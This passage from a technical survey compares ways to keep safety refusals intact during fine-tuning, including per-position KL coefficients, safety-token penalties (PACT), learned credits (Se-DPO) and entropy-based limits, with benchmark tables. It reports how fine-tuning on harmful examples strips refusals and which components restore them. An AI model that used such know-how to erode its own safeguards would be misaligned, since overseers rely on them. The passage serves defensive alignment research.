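Qi and colleagues therefore gave each position its own coefficient $\beta_t$ during supervised fine-tuning. Let $\ell_t$ be the log ratio of the training token's current probability to its probability under the original chat model. Their loss multiplies the token's usual gradient by

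$$\frac{2}{1+e^{\beta_t\ell_t}}.$$

The multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely. If a token's log-probability has risen by 2 nats, for example from 1% to 7.4%, the multiplier is 0.04 with $\beta_t=2$, so training barely raises the token's probability further. With $\beta_t=0.1$ the multiplier is still 0.90. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

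Like DPPO's mask, this loss only withholds gradients, so it isn't a hard cap.

The table shows two separate tests with Llama-2-7B-Chat, one after training on harmful examples and one after training on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Training | Harmful answers after harmful examples | Accuracy after GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 25.5% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| Strong limit on the first five tokens | 4.6% | 37.4% |
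| $\beta_t=0.1$ everywhere | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| $\beta_t=0.5$ everywhere | 7.2% | 34.8% |
| $\beta_t=2$ everywhere | 0.5% | 2.1% |

A strong limit at every position was the safest, but it prevented the model from learning the task. Restricting the limit to the first five tokens kept most of the protection but lowered accuracy by about four points. For Gemma, the same settings did not lower accuracy on GSM8K.

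Some of the protection came from raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. Without this warm-up, the limit on the first tokens still left 29.1% harmful answers after training on harmful examples. The warm-up alone had no effect in that test, leaving 89.4%. But it provided nearly all the protection when the model was trained on a harmless summarization dataset. The rate of harmful answers there was 23.4% with standard fine-tuning, 3.8% with the warm-up alone and 3.2% with both the warm-up and the limit.

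The researchers' explanation is that chat models are very confident in openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while task datasets often start directly with the answer. The first updates therefore have unusually large gradients at the first tokens, which may damage refusals as a side effect. A developer who trains only on harmless data might get most of the benefit by starting slowly.

### Protecting selected words instead of positions

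A refusal can come after the first five tokens, so a limit can also target particular words. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes PACT, which penalizes changes in the probabilities of 50 "safety tokens" at every position and leaves the rest of the vocabulary almost unconstrained.

To find these tokens, they ran a safety-trained model and its base version on the safety-trained model's safe responses to harmful questions. They selected the tokens to which the safety-trained model gave the largest average increase in probability over the base model. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but", "assistant" and a comma. Raising the scores of the 50 selected tokens in base Qwen2.5-7B cut its rate of harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of random tokens had no such effect. Blocking the 50 tokens increased the rate only to 41.5%, so the model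 could also refuse in other words.

The penalty is a KL divergence with the reference model first, computed over the 50 tokens. It multiplies the reference probabilities by each token's safety weight and rescales them to add up to 1, but leaves the fine-tuned model's probabilities unweighted. The penalty is therefore nonzero even for an unchanged model, and it pushes the model towards the tokens with the highest weights. If the program also rescales the fine-tuned model's probabilities, the penalty depends only on the proportions among the 50 tokens, so their combined probability could fall from 90% to 1% without increasing the penalty.

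*Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026) penalizes changes in the safety tokens' scores before the softmax. The penalty would increase if all those scores fell together, but training could still lower the safety tokens' probabilities by raising the scores of other tokens.

For harmful training examples, PACT also mixes in the predictions the reference model makes when the user's request is removed from the context. It does this because the reference model may itself be less inclined to refuse once the context contains a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer.

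In the main tests, 10% of the 5,000 training examples were harmful. Standard fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K gave 81.7% accuracy and 94.5% harmful answers on HarmBench, a safety benchmark. PACT gave 80.9% accuracy and 29.5% harmful answers. The method of Qi and colleagues gave 56.0% and 80.0%, far worse than in their own experiments, so its settings may not transfer well to other models and training data.

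An ablation on a news-classification task shows where PACT's improvement came from. Each row adds one component to the row above.

| Penalty | Task accuracy | Harmful answers on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| KL over the full vocabulary | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| KL over the 50 safety tokens | 88.5% | 69.0% |
| With safety weights | 89.2% | 51.5% |
| With the request removed from part of the reference | 88.7% | 10.5% |
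| With that correction fading later in the response | 89.1% | 13.5% |

Limiting the penalty to the safety tokens lowered the rate by only 4 points on this benchmark, although it helped more on StrongREJECT, another safety test (from 36.7% to 25.9%). It didn't improve task accuracy. The largest gain came from changing the reference. PACT works well as a whole, but these results don't show that it works because it frees the other tokens.

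### Learned coefficients and masked tokens

*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) lets the coefficient at each position change during preference optimization, whereas the methods so far fix their rule before training starts. It starts from the optimal policy derived above, with a separate $\beta_t$ for each position, and defines a token's credit as $c_t=\beta/\beta_t$. A small network computes the credit from the size of the token's log ratio and the reference model's entropy, and the credits in each response are then scaled to average 1. Tokens with large log ratios are supposed to get more credit and hence a weaker KL penalty.

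The credits are updated because the important tokens change during training. Only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth by credit early in training were still in it at the end.

However, the loss doesn't match this derivation. In the optimal policy, a token's reward is $\beta_t$ times its log ratio, plus a term that depends only on the context. The loss should therefore multiply the log ratio by $\beta_t=\beta/c_t$, but Se-DPO multiplies it by $\beta c_t$. This objective corresponds to a stronger penalty on tokens with high credit, the opposite of what the paper intends. But the larger multiplier also gives these tokens larger gradients, so they may still move further in practice. It seems safer to treat the credits as weights on the learning signal than as limits on divergence.

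For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ArmoRM labels, the win rate rose from 40.8% with DPO to 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2, and from 36.2% to 43.3% on Arena-Hard. But the MT-Bench score fell from 8.2 to 6.9, below the 7.9 of the model before preference training. With PairRM labels, the MT-Bench score fell from 8.0 to 7.4. For the two smaller models that Zhao and colleagues trained, MT-Bench scores rose or barely changed.

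EKSFT, from Liu, Sun and colleagues, treats large divergences in the opposite way. It masks tokens with high entropy or high KL divergence during supervised training. It needs its KL penalty on those tokens because masking doesn't stop the model's predictions there from changing. The divergence at masked tokens kept rising as the model learned from the others.

EKSFT is meant to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, where a model that has lost its variety has less to explore. Its advantage over standard supervised training lasted through a much longer stage of reinforcement learning. After supervised training on 3,000 examples and reinforcement learning on 43,000 more, Qwen3-8B solved 51.1% of problems on average with EKSFT and 48.3% with standard supervised training. It solved 78.3% of problems at least once in 32 attempts with EKSFT, compared with 72.7%. Qwen3-4B showed similar gains.

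### Limiting by size or by role

A developer can restrict a position because its divergence is large or because of what its token does in the response. A maximum or a CVaR selects positions only by the size of their divergence. The limits on opening tokens and on safety words select them by the token's role, as does Archer, which uses entropy as a proxy for that role.

A limit on the largest divergences applies equally to a lost refusal, a nonsense token and a fault nobody has thought of, so the developer doesn't need to know in advance what might go wrong. But large changes can also be useful, as the cross-sampling experiments on mathematics showed. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in supervised training. If a model gives the correct next token a low probability, the example may contain something the model has yet to learn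 or contradict something it has already learned well, and the probability alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

A limit high enough to allow the useful changes would also allow large shifts toward absurd tokens. Most of the tokens that DAPO promoted to first place had a base probability of at least 1%, and a cap of 4.6 nats would let any token that likely become certain. The same cap would let a one-in-a-million token rise to 38%. KL averages over the vocabulary, so a complete switch to a plausible token can have about the same KL as a partial switch to an absurd one.

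Limiting each token's probability ratio separates these cases better. If no token can become more than 100 times as likely as under the reference model, a 1% token can still become certain, but a one-in-a-million token can't exceed 0.01%. The limit still doesn't identify harmful changes between plausible tokens. If "Yes" and "No" both start at 50%, a complete switch to the wrong one produces a divergence of only 0.7 nats.

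Role-based limits can handle that case if the developer knows which tokens matter. They can be very strict at a few positions without interfering with the task elsewhere. But they protect only the positions the developer chooses, and the right positions can differ between models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that suppresses unsafe text throughout a response, not just at the start. At positions 20 to 100, the paper's measure of suppression averaged 9.0 for this method, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. A strong limit on the first five tokens would do little to preserve the suppression at those later positions.

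Developers can answer part of this objection by measuring each token's role instead of guessing it. Qi and colleagues and the PACT researchers both located the important tokens by comparing a safety-trained model with its base version, and a developer could repeat that comparison for each new model. However, the comparison requires a suitable base model and finds only the tokens that matter for the requests in the test set.

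Entropy requires no such comparison, so Archer and the entropy-dependent budgets for coherence can use it on any text. But Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is only a rough guide to a token's role. For example, a well-trained chat model gives the first word of a refusal a probability close to 1, so entropy is low and an entropy rule would keep the limit tight there. If the probability is instead split between refusing and complying, entropy is high, and the same rule would relax the limit where a small shift could change the whole answer.
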